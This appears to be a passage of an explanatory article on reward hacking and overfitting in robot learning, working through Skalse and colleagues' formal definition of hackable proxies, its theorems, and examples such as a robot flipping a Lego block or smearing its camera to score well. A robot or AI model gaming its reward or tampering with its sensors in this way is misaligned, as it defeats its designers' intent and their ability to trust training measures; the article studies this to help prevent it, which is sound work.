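# Reward hacking and overfitting to demonstrations in robot learning

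## How are learning robots told what to do, and what counts as a failure?

In robot learning, robots learn their behaviour from data or from trial and error, so engineers don't have to program each movement by hand. The two main methods use different kinds of instruction. In reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which scores what the robot does, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that scores highly. In imitation learning, a person or an existing controller demonstrates the task, and an algorithm fits a model that reproduces the demonstrations.

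Each method has a characteristic way of failing. A robot can earn a high score without doing what its designer intended, which researchers call reward hacking. A robot can also reproduce its demonstrations almost perfectly and then fail at a slightly different table, which is usually called overfitting. In both cases, the training numbers look good even though the robot behaves badly.

### One kitchen, three instructions

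An engineer could program a wheeled robot arm by hand to tidy a kitchen after dinner. Such a program is usually a finite state machine, which is a list of modes with rules for which events move the robot from one mode to another. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026) works through the controller of a parking gate, which needs four modes (down, raising, up, lowering) and five kinds of event. A kitchen robot needs far more, because the number of modes can multiply with every factor that matters, such as whether the dishwasher is open or whether someone is standing in front of it. The program also contains sensible responses only to situations the engineer foresaw. Its great advantage is that people can read it and check it formally.

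A designer who uses a reward function doesn't have to explain how to grip a wine glass. The designer might give the robot 1 point when the kitchen is tidy and 0 otherwise, or spread points over the stages of the job. *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (Bharadhwaj, 2021) describes roboticists doing both. The all-or-nothing reward is hard to learn from because an untrained robot almost never earns the point. Rewarding each stage gives the robot more guidance, but it also gives the designer more chances to make a mistake. With either reward, the robot has to learn by trial and error, and in a real kitchen some of those trials break plates.

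The last option is to show the robot what to do. A person steers the arm through the job fifty times while cameras and joint sensors record everything. Gammelli and colleagues point out that this can sometimes be easier, more efficient or safer than programming the task or encoding it in a formula. But the recordings also include many details irrelevant to tidying, such as the colour of the tablecloth or the demonstrator's habit of starting on the left, and nothing in them marks which details matter.

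### States, actions and return

In reinforcement learning, a *state* $s$ describes the situation at one moment, such as where the dishes are, where the arm is, and whether the door is open. An *action* $a$ is what the robot does next. A *policy* $\pi$ is the rule, now usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to what it does, sometimes partly at random. The mathematics is simplest if the robot observes the whole state and the next state depends only on the current state and action. Such a system, together with its rewards, is a Markov decision process. Real robots observe only what their sensors pick up, which causes further problems.

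At each time step $t$ the robot receives a *reward* $r_t = R(s_t, a_t)$. The *return* of one run is the discounted sum

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A small $\gamma$ gives most of the weight to immediate reward, and any $\gamma$ below 1 keeps the sum finite over an endless run, provided that the rewards are bounded. The *value* of a policy, $J(\pi)$, is its expected return.

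There is a second way to compute the same value, and much of the theory of reward hacking depends on it. Define the *visit count* $F^\pi(s,a)$ as the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with a visit at time $t$ counting as $\gamma^t$ of a visit. Then, as Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write it,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^\pi(s,a).$$

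This simply adds up rewards by type of event rather than moment by moment, multiplying the reward for each type by how often it happens.

A toy kitchen shows how to calculate a robot's value from visit counts and rewards. The counter is either cluttered or clear. When it is cluttered, the robot can tidy or wait, and when it is clear, the robot can wait or unpack the dishes again. Every action succeeds, the run starts with clutter, and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.9$. Suppose the household gains 1 point for every step that begins with a clear counter, loses 1 point each time the robot tidies (because of noise, electricity and wear), and gets 0 points when the robot waits amid clutter. A robot that tidies at once and then waits has a discounted visit count of 1 for tidying and $0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$ for waiting at a clear counter. Its value is $(-1 \times 1) + (1 \times 9) = 8$.

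| Policy | Tidy (cluttered) | Wait (cluttered) | Wait (clear) | Unpack (clear) | Value to the household | Value at 1 point per act of tidying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy, then wait | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Flip a coin each step: tidy or wait | 0.91 | 0.91 | 8.18 | 0 | 7.27 | 0.91 |
| Wait for ever | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tidy and unpack by turns | 5.26 | 0 | 0 | 4.74 | −0.53 | 5.26 |

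The visit counts in every row add up to 10, which is $1/(1-\gamma)$. They depend on the policy and on how the kitchen works. The reward function only assigns weights to these counts, and different weights put the same four policies in a different order.

### True reward and proxy reward

The last column of the table shows the policies' scores when a designer reasons that the robot is there to tidy and awards 1 point per act of tidying. The policy that takes the dishes out and puts them away all night now scores highest of the four, although it is the worst by the household's own measure.

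The household's weights are the *true reward*, the reward function that would rank policies as the designer wants. The weights the robot trains on are the *proxy reward*. Skalse and colleagues use "reward hacking" to mean that optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance by the true reward, and we use the term in that sense from here on.

In a real kitchen, nobody has written down the true reward, which is why designers use a proxy. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests treating the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. A designer typically checks that the reward produces the right behaviour in the training scenarios they have in mind, but on a new type of terrain the same reward may lead to behaviour they never considered. Usually the reward leaves something out. Bharadhwaj gives the example of a robot rewarded for placing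 a cup of water at the right spot on a table with electronics on the way. A sensible person would move the electronics first, but the robot's reward includes no penalty for spilling water on them.

The usual reference for the term "reward hacking" is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which lists avoiding it among five research problems. The paper's running example is an office-cleaning robot. If the robot earns reward for not seeing any mess, it might close its eyes, and if it earns reward for cleaning up messes, it might make some. The paper uses the term informally and somewhat more narrowly than Skalse does, for objectives with an "easy" solution that meets the objective as written but defeats its intent. It treats a robot that knocks over a vase because the vase is in the way as a separate problem, negative side effects. Skalse's wording covers the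 vase case too, since a proxy that leaves out the vase is an imperfect proxy.

### What copying leaves out

Imitation learning seems to avoid the whole business, since nobody writes a reward. Its simplest form is *behaviour cloning*, which treats the demonstrations as a table of questions and answers. Each entry pairs an observation $o_i$ with the action $a_i$ that the demonstrator took, and training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to make the average prediction error small:

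$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \pi_\theta(o_i) - a_i \rVert^2.$$

Other measures of error can replace the squared error. For a policy that outputs probabilities, a common choice is $-\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o_i)$, which is small when the network gives the demonstrator's action a high probability.

The formula doesn't account for the consequences of an error. An error of five millimetres counts the same whether the gripper is crossing empty air or closing on the stem of a glass, though only the second is likely to break the glass. The formula also averages over the situations that the *demonstrator* got into, so in effect it weights errors by how often the demonstrator visited each situation. The robot's performance depends on how often the robot itself visits each one, and this changes as soon as it acts differently from the demonstrator. Gammelli and colleagues describe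 how small errors carry the robot into situations that the demonstrations rarely or never covered, where its predictions are worse, which carries it further still. Researchers call the mismatch between the demonstrator's situations and the robot's *covariate shift*, and the growth of the errors *compounding error*.

Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the return adds up rewards over the states that the robot itself brings about. If the reward penalizes broken glass, a bad grip lowers the return even when the glass breaks minutes later.

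### Two meanings of overfitting

The word "overfitting" covers two different complaints about an imitator, and papers do not always say which they mean.

In ordinary machine learning, a model overfits when it does well on its training examples and badly on fresh examples from the same source. To check the kitchen robot for this, the engineer trains on forty of the fifty demonstrations and measures the prediction error on the other ten. If the error is much larger on those ten than on the forty, the network has memorised its training demonstrations. This test is easy to run because the robot doesn't have to move. Gammelli and colleagues warn of this kind of overfitting when a model is too complex for the amount of data. The usual remedies are more data, a simpler model, and stopping training earlier.

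A policy can pass that test and still fail in the kitchen. The ten held-out demonstrations have the same demonstrator, tablecloth and camera position as the other forty, so a network that relies on the tablecloth will predict them very well but can fail when someone changes the tablecloth. Here, *overfitting to demonstrations* means fitting their particular details so closely that the policy fails when conditions change. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a car that copies an expert's right turn at one junction but has no guidance at junctions the expert never visited.

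A robot that passes the held-out test may still fail in the same kitchen, with the same tablecloth, when its own small errors take it off the demonstrated path. Some people call that overfitting too, but the label is a little misleading, because the network may have fitted its data very well and simply have no data for the situation it has reached. In both cases, error on held-out demonstrations measures only how well the network predicts a demonstrator, so the only way to find out how well the robot tidies is to test it on the task.

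### Wrong objective or poor learning

A robot may misbehave because its objective was wrong or because it failed to achieve the right one. Amodei and colleagues consider a specification wrong if maximising it leads to harmful results "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". A robot that unpacks the dishes in order to tidy them again has a wrong specification, and a better learning algorithm would only make it do this faster. A robot that drops china because it practised on plastic has failed to learn, and practice with china should help. Amodei and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, in which the designer can recognise good behaviour, say by having a person inspect the kitchen, but cannot do so after every trial. The robot then has to extrapolate from a few inspections.

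Each kind of failure can hide the other. A weak search algorithm may never find the trick of unpacking the dishes, so the faulty reward looks good until someone uses a better algorithm.

In imitation learning, it is hard to distinguish a badly specified task from a badly learned one, because the demonstrations are both the specification and the training data. Suppose none of a robot's fifty demonstrations includes broken glass, and the robot one day pushes its arm through the shards of one. It would be correct to say either that the robot had too little data or that nobody told it what to do about broken glass. Even a perfect learner could not work out what to do from the recordings, because many different aims would have produced the same demonstrations. Gammelli and colleagues make the same point about inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from demonstrations.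 Many reward functions fit any given set of demonstrations, including the useless one that assigns zero to everything.

Some cases are still clear. If the demonstrator always leaves the fridge door open, a robot that copies them perfectly will too, and more recordings from the same person will not help.

### What would count as a guarantee

A *guarantee* is a claim, proved or statistically bounded, that behaviour meets a stated requirement under stated assumptions. "The arm never exceeds walking pace near a person, provided that the person detector works" is a guarantee if someone can prove it. Testing can also support a guarantee. If a robot completes 300 test runs without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%, but this depends heavily on the assumption that the runs are independent and that future evenings resemble the test evenings.

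A policy with a high expected return can still fail badly, even when the return is measured by the true reward, because expected return is an average. Suppose a policy earns 100 points on 999 evenings out of 1,000 and loses 1,000 points on the remaining one, when it leaves a tea towel on a lit hob. Its expected return is 98.9, so it ranks above a more cautious policy that earns 95 points every evening and never starts a fire. Engineers also normally have only the proxy return in training conditions, which may have little to do with the true reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore advises logging real task metrics separately from the training reward.

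Low imitation error is an even weaker assurance, because it is averaged over situations the demonstrator encountered, not those the robot gets into. Bharadhwaj wrote in 2021 that machine learning offers "very weak or no guarantees" about how a trained model will behave in deployment, and that the known bounds for deep networks under changed conditions were largely trivial. Control theory does have methods for proving safety, and some also work for learned policies when engineers can assume enough about how the robot and its surroundings behave.

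Even a sound guarantee covers only the written requirement. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that a robot trained under explicit safety constraints can satisfy all of them and still hack a reward that misses the real aim. For example, the robot that unpacks and re-tidies the same dishes all night could satisfy a constraint against bumping into people.

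## What exactly is reward hacking on Skalse's definition?

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if it and the true reward could ever rank two policies in opposite orders. The looser description of reward hacking, that optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance by the true reward, leaves open how poor the performance must be, compared with what, and after how much training. Their definition avoids these questions and is precise enough to prove theorems about. The main theorem is discouraging, because almost every useful proxy is hackable once the robot can randomise. The main objection to the definition is that it sets too strict a test for proxies.

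### Two policies in opposite orders

Take two reward functions, $R_1$ and $R_2$, and write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for a policy's value under each. Fix an environment, meaning the states, the actions, how actions change the state, where runs start, and the discount factor. Also fix a set $\Pi$ of policies to consider. Under the paper's Definition 1, $R_1$ and $R_2$ are *hackable* relative to $\Pi$ and the environment if $\Pi$ contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

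$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Otherwise they are *unhackable*. In words, the pair is hackable if some change of policy raises one expected return and lowers the other. Both inequalities are strict, so a change that raises the proxy return but leaves the true return unchanged does not make the pair hackable.

In the toy kitchen, switching from "tidy, then wait" to "tidy and unpack by turns" is such a change, since it raises the tidying score and lowers the value to the household. If we remove the unpacking policy, the other three policies have the same order under both measures, so the same two reward functions are unhackable on that smaller set. Whether a proxy is hackable therefore depends on which policies are being considered, and the set has to be specified.

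Two reward functions are *equivalent* on $\Pi$ if they put its policies in the same order. A reward function is *trivial* on $\Pi$ if every policy there has the same value, as with a constant reward. Equivalent rewards are unhackable, and a trivial reward is unhackable with respect to any other reward function because it ranks no policy above another. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any other unhackable pairs exist.

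The definition does not specify which reward is the proxy, which is odd because the robot trains on only one of them. The paper considers distinguishing the two by looking only at training paths along which the proxy return keeps rising, but finds that this changes nothing, because if $R_1$ is the proxy, going from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ is already such a path.

The definition compares arbitrary pairs of policies, not just the policy that is best by the proxy, because training is a search that often stops well short of that policy. Along the way it produces a series of policies that tend to score better and better, and a proxy can have the right optimum and still rank everything below it badly. The paper proves that any policy is optimal under some reward function, such as one that gives 0 for the actions the policy sometimes takes and −1 for the rest.

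The definition also doesn't depend on how the robot gets its score. If a robot smears its own camera so that the mess detector finds nothing, its policy has a high proxy return and a low true return. Skalse and colleagues therefore treat tampering with sensors or the stored reward as a special case of reward hacking.

### From hackable to hacked

Hackability is a property of two reward functions, and one can establish it without training anything. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) applies the definition to an actual course of training, in which language models learn from an automatic checker that accepts or rejects each answer. The proxy reward is the share of answers the checker accepts, and the true reward is the share that are correct.

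Suppose that the accepted share rises from 50% to 80% during training, and that wrong answers which fool the checker rise from 5% to 20% of all answers. Correct answers have then risen from 45% to 60%, so the change does not count as hacking on Skalse's definition, even though a quarter of the accepted answers are now wrong, up from a tenth. If correctness falls at any moment while acceptance is rising, the policies just before and just after the fall form a hackable pair, even if correctness later recovers. A roboticist can use the same test by saving the policy at intervals and looking for two saved copies between which the proxy return went up and the real task measure went down.

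### Three rooms to clean

The paper's main example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A reward function is a list of three non-negative numbers, one for each room, and the return is the sum of the numbers for the rooms the robot cleans. With rewards [1, 2, 3], a robot that cleans the attic and the kitchen gets a return of 4. There are eight policies, from cleaning no rooms to cleaning all three.

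| True reward | Proxy reward | Two policies in opposite orders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 0] | None | Unhackable |
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 0, 0] | Attic alone (true 1, proxy 1); bedroom and kitchen (true 2, proxy 0) | Hackable |
| [1, 1.5, 2] | [1, 1, 1] | None | Unhackable |
| [1, 1.5, 3] | [1, 1, 1] | Kitchen alone (true 3, proxy 1); attic and bedroom (true 2.5, proxy 2) | Hackable |

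In the top half of the table, the designer leaves rooms out. Omitting the kitchen does no harm, but omitting the bedroom as well makes one room look better than two. In the bottom half, the designer rounds off the differences between rooms. This works until the kitchen is worth more than the other two rooms combined, which happens at 2.5 with these numbers.

Skalse and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, that a proxy can leave out details if all of them together matter less than any one detail it includes. This is a reasonable first check, but it isn't sufficient. Suppose the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth [1, 1.5, 0.8] and the proxy is [1, 1.5, 0]. The proxy passes the check because the kitchen matters less than either of the other rooms. Yet the attic and kitchen together are worth 1.8 against 1.5 for the bedroom, while the proxy scores them 1 against 1.5. Skalse and colleagues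 concede in the appendix that no simple rule seems to work and that one has to check every pair of sets of rooms, which for ten rooms means 1,024 sets and over half a million pairs.

The paper also defines a *simplification*, the kind of proxy that designers usually hope to write. $R_2$ is a simplification of $R_1$ if it never reverses a ranking, keeps every tie in $R_1$, and turns at least one strict preference into a tie. The flat reward [1, 1, 1] is a simplification of [1, 1.5, 2] because it only adds ties between policies with different true values. The proxy [1, 1, 0] is not a simplification of the true reward [1, 1, 1], even though the two are unhackable, because it assigns different values to cleaning only the attic and cleaning only the kitchen, which are equally good by the true reward.

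### What happens when the robot randomises

So far the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. Now let it clean each room with some probability, and go back to the apparently safe pair, with true reward [1, 1, 1] and proxy [1, 1, 0]. A robot that always cleans the attic and the kitchen has a true return of 2 and a proxy return of 1. A robot that always cleans the attic, and cleans the bedroom half the time, has an expected return of 1.5 by both measures. The proxy return goes up from 1 to 1.5 and the true return goes down from 2 to 1.5, so the pair is hackable after all. (The paper does not work this case. The arithmetic is our own.)

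The other safe pair fails in the same way. With true reward [1, 1.5, 2] and proxy [1, 1, 1], always cleaning the kitchen gives a true return of 2 and a proxy return of 1. Always cleaning the attic, and also cleaning the bedroom one time in five, gives a true return of 1.3 and a proxy return of 1.2, so switching to this policy raises the proxy return but lowers the true return.

Another example in the paper uses a smooth bump as the true reward and a flat-topped step as the proxy, much like the way people often specify robot tasks. Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a mark. The true reward is 1 on the mark and falls off gradually, to 0.4 at 1.9 cm and 0.3 at 2.1 cm. The proxy gives 1 point for anything within 2 cm and 0 otherwise. For single placements the proxy looks harmless, because a closer cup never scores less. But a robot that always misses by 1.9 cm averages 1 on the proxy and 0.4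 on the true reward, while one that hits the mark half the time and misses by 2.1 cm the other half averages 0.5 on the proxy and 0.65 on the true reward. An unsteady arm is enough to cause this, even if the robot isn't programmed to act randomly.

### Why almost nothing survives

The general result depends on expected return being a weighted sum of visit counts. If a robot follows one policy on 99% of runs and another on 1%, its visit counts are the weighted average of the two policies' counts, and its expected return is the same weighted average of their expected returns, whichever reward function we use.

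This means that two non-trivial rewards can be unhackable only if they are equivalent. Suppose that $R_1$ and $R_2$ are unhackable and non-trivial but not equivalent. Then some pair of policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, must tie by one reward and differ by the other, say $J_1(\pi) = J_1(\pi')$ and $J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$. Since $R_1$ is not trivial, some other policy $\rho$ has a different value by $R_1$. If that value is higher, suppose the robot follows $\pi'$ but switches to $\rho$ on a tiny fraction of runs. Its return by $R_1$ is now slightly above that of $\pi$, but its return by $R_2$ has barely changed and is still below that of $\pi$. The two rewards are therefore hackable, which contradicts the assumption. If the value of $\rho$ is lower, mixing it into $\pi$ gives the same contradiction. Skalse and colleagues prove this slightly differently, by mixing the best policy with the worst.

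A robot that tosses a coin at the start of a run has to remember the result, but the paper is mainly about policies that choose an action from the current state alone. Mixing the action probabilities of two such policies is not equivalent to choosing one of them at the start. In the paper's hallway example, choosing between "always go left" and "always go right" at the start means keeping to one direction, while mixing them at every step means going back and forth in the middle.

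A set of policies is *open* if, for every policy in it, all sufficiently small changes to the action probabilities give another policy in the set. Theorem 1 states that if an environment has finitely many states and actions and $\Pi$ contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on $\Pi$ are equivalent on $\Pi$.

The proof treats each policy's visit counts as the coordinates of a point. Small changes to a policy can move its point in every available direction, so a policy in the open set is surrounded by a small ball of points that all belong to other policies in the set. The points with the same return as this policy under $R_1$ form a flat surface through the ball, as do those with the same return under $R_2$. If the two surfaces cross, the ball contains points between them where one return is higher and the other lower than at the original policy,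 which makes the pair hackable. The surfaces of an unhackable pair must therefore coincide. Because return is linear, surfaces that coincide here have the same tilt everywhere, so the two rewards have the same ties across all of $\Pi$ and, since there are no reversals, the same order.

The set of all policies contains an open set, so the theorem applies to it. The paper's abstract is a little misleading here, since it describes unhackability over all randomised policies as requiring one of the rewards to be constant. Equivalent rewards are also unhackable, and they need not be identical. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) sets out exactly how they can differ. A designer can multiply all rewards by a positive number, and can shift reward among the outcomes of an action as long as the average for that action stays the same. The designer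 can also use *potential shaping*, which assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to every state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$. Over a whole run these additions cancel, except for a term that depends on the starting state.

In the toy kitchen, let $\Phi$ be 1 for a clear counter and 0 for a cluttered one. Shaping then adds a bonus of 0.9 for tidying, a penalty of 0.1 for each step spent waiting at a clear counter, and a penalty of 1 for unpacking. The robot that unpacks all night has a visit count of 5.26 for tidying, so its bonuses total $0.9 \times 5.26 \approx 4.74$, and its penalties also total 4.74. A designer can therefore reward tidying without changing the order of any policies, but only if the reward also penalizes undoing it by the right amount.

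Corollary 2 shows that Theorem 1 still applies under two restrictions one might use to exclude policies that no sensible learning algorithm would produce. The first keeps only policies with a return within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The second keeps only policies that are nearly deterministic, meaning that in every state they take some action with probability at least $\delta$. The theorem applies to both restricted sets because they contain open sets for any $\varepsilon > 0$ and any $\delta < 1$.

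The cleaning robot example shows that true return can differ sharply even between policies with nearly optimal proxy returns. With proxy [1, 1, 0], the best possible proxy return is 2. A policy that always cleans the attic and kitchen, and cleans the bedroom 95% of the time, has a proxy return of 1.95 and a true return of 2.95. A policy that always cleans the attic and bedroom, but never the kitchen, has a return of 2 by both measures. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy return by 0.05 but lowers the true return by 0.95.

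Staying close to a trusted base policy does not avoid the theorem either, as Skalse points out in a later Alignment Forum summary, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*. Any neighbourhood of the base policy contains an open set, so the theorem still applies. The harm possible within a small neighbourhood may well be small, but the definition does not measure harm.

### Short lists of policies

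When the set of policies is finite, by Theorem 2, every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable and not equivalent to it. The proof gradually changes the true reward into its exact opposite. At some point the ranking of a pair of policies has to flip, and just before it flips, the two policies tie. The reward at the first such tie has at least one extra tie and no reversals.

The theorem as first published needs a small correction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out that it fails if all the visit counts lie on a single line, as they always do for a set of two policies. A reward can only rank one of the two policies higher or rank them equally, so a non-trivial proxy either agrees completely with a non-trivial true reward or reverses it. The correction excludes this case and leaves the rest of the argument unchanged.

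Two-policy sets turn up in practice. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired proxy is unhackable relative to a set containing only a reference policy and the policy optimal for the repaired proxy. This result is useful for choosing between those two policies, but it doesn't cover the policies that training passes through between them.

Theorem 3 gives the condition for a true reward to have a non-trivial simplification. The test groups policies that tie under the true reward, then counts the independent directions in which visit counts vary within the groups. A simplification must keep those ties, so the return it assigns can't change along any of these directions. A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when the visit counts vary in at least two further dimensions. One is needed to express the original reward, and the second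 allows the reward to change direction. If no policies tie, a non-trivial simplification exists whenever the visit counts don't all lie on one line.

A world with two rooms, 0 and 1, gives an idea of how tight these constraints are. At each step the robot chooses which room to be in next. It starts in either room with equal probability, and the discount factor is 0.5. There are four deterministic policies: settle in room 0, settle in room 1, stay put wherever it starts, and switch rooms at every step. Four policies can come in 24 strict orders, but Skalse and colleagues found by computer that only 12 of the 24 are possible under any reward function. The visit counts explain why. Working them out by hand gives

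$$3\,J(\text{stay put}) + J(\text{switch}) = 2\,J(\text{settle in 0}) + 2\,J(\text{settle in 1})$$

for *every* reward function. So no reward can rank staying put and switching both above the two settling policies, for example.

In each of the 12 possible orders, exactly two of the six pairs of policies can tie without forcing all four to tie. One reward in the paper gives values of 1 for settling in room 0, 1 for staying put, 3 for settling in room 1 and 5 for switching. This reward is a simplification of an order in which staying put is slightly better than settling in room 0. No non-trivial simplification of the same order makes staying put tie with settling in room 1. The example also shows that "dimension" in Theorem 3 has to mean the dimension of the flat surface that the visit counts lie on, which is 2 here. The paper describes it as the number of linearly independent vectors, which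 is 3 here and would wrongly allow a further tie.

Designers should take little comfort from the existence of unhackable proxies for finite sets of policies. *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking* explains that these proxies exist essentially because one can change the true reward slightly without reversing any rankings in a finite set, and considers the result unlikely to help in practice. To build such a proxy, the designer would already need something very close to the true reward. As the cleaning robot showed, a proxy that is safe for eight deterministic policies can also stop being safe once the robot acts at random.

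### Can a narrow task reward be safe?

People would like to give a robot a narrow reward, such as one for washing dishes, without describing everything else they care about. Skalse and colleagues treat the narrow reward as a proxy for a true reward that encodes those broad values. The two rewards are not equivalent and neither is trivial, so by Theorem 1 they are hackable. Skalse and colleagues warn against strong conclusions, but infer that reward functions must encode broad human values "or risk being hacked". Since that looks very hard, they suggest considering alternatives to reward optimisation, such as imitation learning.

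The step from "different rewards" to "hackable" is sound, with one exception that matters for robots. Two rewards that look quite different can be equivalent in a sufficiently restricted environment, so the paper's statement that narrow and broad rewards will "invariably be hackable" is slightly too strong. Suppose that the kitchen robot cannot take clean dishes out again. Each act of tidying then takes 1 point from the household's reward and adds 9 discounted points for a clear counter. The value to the household is 8 times the tidying score for every policy, randomised or not, so the crude reward of 1 point per act of tidying is safe. Engineers who put a robot in a cage or remove a tool from its arm are sometimes doing something like this. Such restrictions won't help much in a real kitchen, though, because an arm that can put a plate away can also drop it.

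The step from "hackable" to "unsafe to optimise" is much weaker. One hackable pair of policies is enough to satisfy the definition, even if training would never go near it. The paper gives the example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. This policy might leave the dishes dirty, so it would have a low proxy return but an enormous true return. Paired with any ordinary dishwashing policy, it makes the two rewards hackable, but missing it is not a practical concern because the robot was never going to find it. Such cases count because the definition is symmetric, and the paper describes this as the main problem with the definition's strictness. Simple policies with low proxy return and high true return are more worrying, because a robot may find one early on, leading people to trust the proxy, and then abandon it as training continues.

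Whether a hackable proxy is actually hacked depends on the path training takes. A second proof of Theorem 1 in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* helps to show this using the gradients of the two returns, which are the directions in which small changes to the policy raise each return fastest. If the gradients point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other, so there is a hackable pair. But training usually follows the proxy's gradient, and if that gradient is at less than a right angle to the true one, a small enough step along it raises both returns.

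The cleaning robot with proxy [1, 1, 0] is an example. Following the proxy's gradient makes the robot clean the attic and the bedroom more often and doesn't change how often it cleans the kitchen, so the true return never falls, even though the rewards are hackable. Now suppose that the battery lasts for only two rooms and that the kitchen's true reward is slightly higher than the other rooms'. A robot that starts out cleaning the attic and the kitchen will switch from the kitchen to the bedroom, which lowers the true return. This happens because earning more proxy reward uses up a resource, the battery, that the robot needs to earn true reward.

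*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* acknowledges that unhackability guarantees no hacking will occur, but hackability is far from a guarantee that it will. The paper cites experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022) in which training on deliberately imperfect proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings, and it notes that practitioners had so far usually avoided hacking with some care. It also proposes counting only disagreements above some size, or weighting policies by how likely training is to reach them. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition "clearly too restrictive" because it rules out practically every proxy anyone would use.

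That criticism seems right if the purpose is to tell good proxies from bad ones, since nearly every proxy fails the test. The theorem holds up better as a limit on what a designer may claim. Someone who trains a robot on a narrow reward, without restricting the choice of policy, cannot argue that the reward is safe just because it omits only unimportant things. They need a further argument about how far training will go, which policies it can reach, or what the robot can physically do. Skalse and colleagues similarly recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a safe and controlled setting, then validating the policy itself before deploying it.

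### Robots with continuous states

All these theorems assume finitely many states and actions. A robot's joint angles vary continuously, and its camera images may as well. Skalse and colleagues leave more general environments to future work, and so does *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, which also leaves out robots that observe only part of the state.

Some of the theory does seem to carry over to continuous states, where visit counts become a *measure* that gives the expected discounted number of visits to any region of states and actions. The return is still linear in this measure, because it is the integral of the reward against it. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) covers a very general class of continuous spaces, in which every policy, including one with memory, has the same measure as some randomised policy without memory. *Extreme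 occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery* (2023), which also allows continuous states and actions, notes that these measures form a convex space, so a weighted average of two of them is another. The argument about fragile ties needs only these properties and bounded rewards. So if a robot observes the full state and may follow any randomised policy, two non-trivial rewards should again be unhackable only if they are equivalent. This is our own inference from those results, and it covers only the set of all policies.

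Real robots search only the policies that one neural network can represent. The network has finitely many adjustable parameters, while the space of all policies over continuous states has infinitely many dimensions. The network's policies therefore form a thin surface in that space and contain no open set, so Theorem 1 does not apply to them. Skalse and colleagues show that a pair of rewards may or may not be hackable on infinite sets of this kind. Suppose that policies A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0 by the true reward, and 2, 1 and 1 by the proxy. The rewards are unhackable on a set containing A and all mixtures of B with C, but hackable if the set also includes mixtures of A with B and of A with C. Moving from half A and half B to 70% A and 30% C then raises the proxy reward from 1.5 to 1.7 but lowers the true reward from 1.5 to 1.4.

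Part of the gradient argument still applies to any policy whose returns vary smoothly with its parameters. If, at even one setting of the network, the gradients of the two returns are non-zero and point in different directions, then some small adjustment raises one return and lowers the other. For a proxy to be unhackable, the gradient of its return must therefore point in the same direction as that of the true return wherever both are non-zero. This is very unlikely with millions of parameters and two genuinely different rewards, but no theorem here rules it out.

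The tie argument can fail under partial observation. If two different states of the kitchen produce the same camera image, a policy without memory has to treat them alike, and there may be no such policy whose visit counts are the average of two others'. The theorems therefore don't determine which proxies, if any, are unhackable for a robot that acts only on its current camera image.

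## How do hand-written rewards go wrong on robots?

Hand-written rewards mostly go wrong through small choices that look sensible at the time. A designer measures something that usually accompanies success, guesses the size of a penalty, leaves a joint out of the reward, or trusts the simulator's physics. Skalse's theorems show that almost any such proxy is hackable if the robot can randomise its actions, but they don't show which mistakes training will exploit. The evidence for that comes from what robots have done, mostly in simulation.

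### Measuring the wrong thing

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2017 experiment by Popov and colleagues in which a robot arm had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm wasn't touching the block. The arm learned to flip the red block over, which left its bottom face on top.

A block's bottom face is about one block's height above the table whether the block is upside down on the table or upright on another block. The reward therefore hardly distinguished flipping from stacking, and flipping is much easier. Suppose flipping works on 95% of attempts, stacking works on 60%, and each success earns 1 point. Switching from stacking to flipping then raises the proxy return from 0.6 to 0.95 and lowers the true return from 0.6 to 0.

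Krakovna and colleagues suggest also requiring the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Both conditions are obvious after seeing the flipped block but easy to miss beforehand, because people picture a stacked block the right way up.

A reward can also measure the right thing but respond too weakly to small errors. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, October 2026) describes a case from training a simulated humanoid robot, 1.91 m tall, to walk and stand. The paper is a preprint by one independent researcher. Its results come from one robot and a single training seed (one random starting point), so they can show that an error occurs but not how common it is. The paper is still unusually useful because it gives measurements for mistakes that engineers normally fix without writing them up.

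The humanoid earned reward for matching a commanded velocity, using a formula common in legged robotics:

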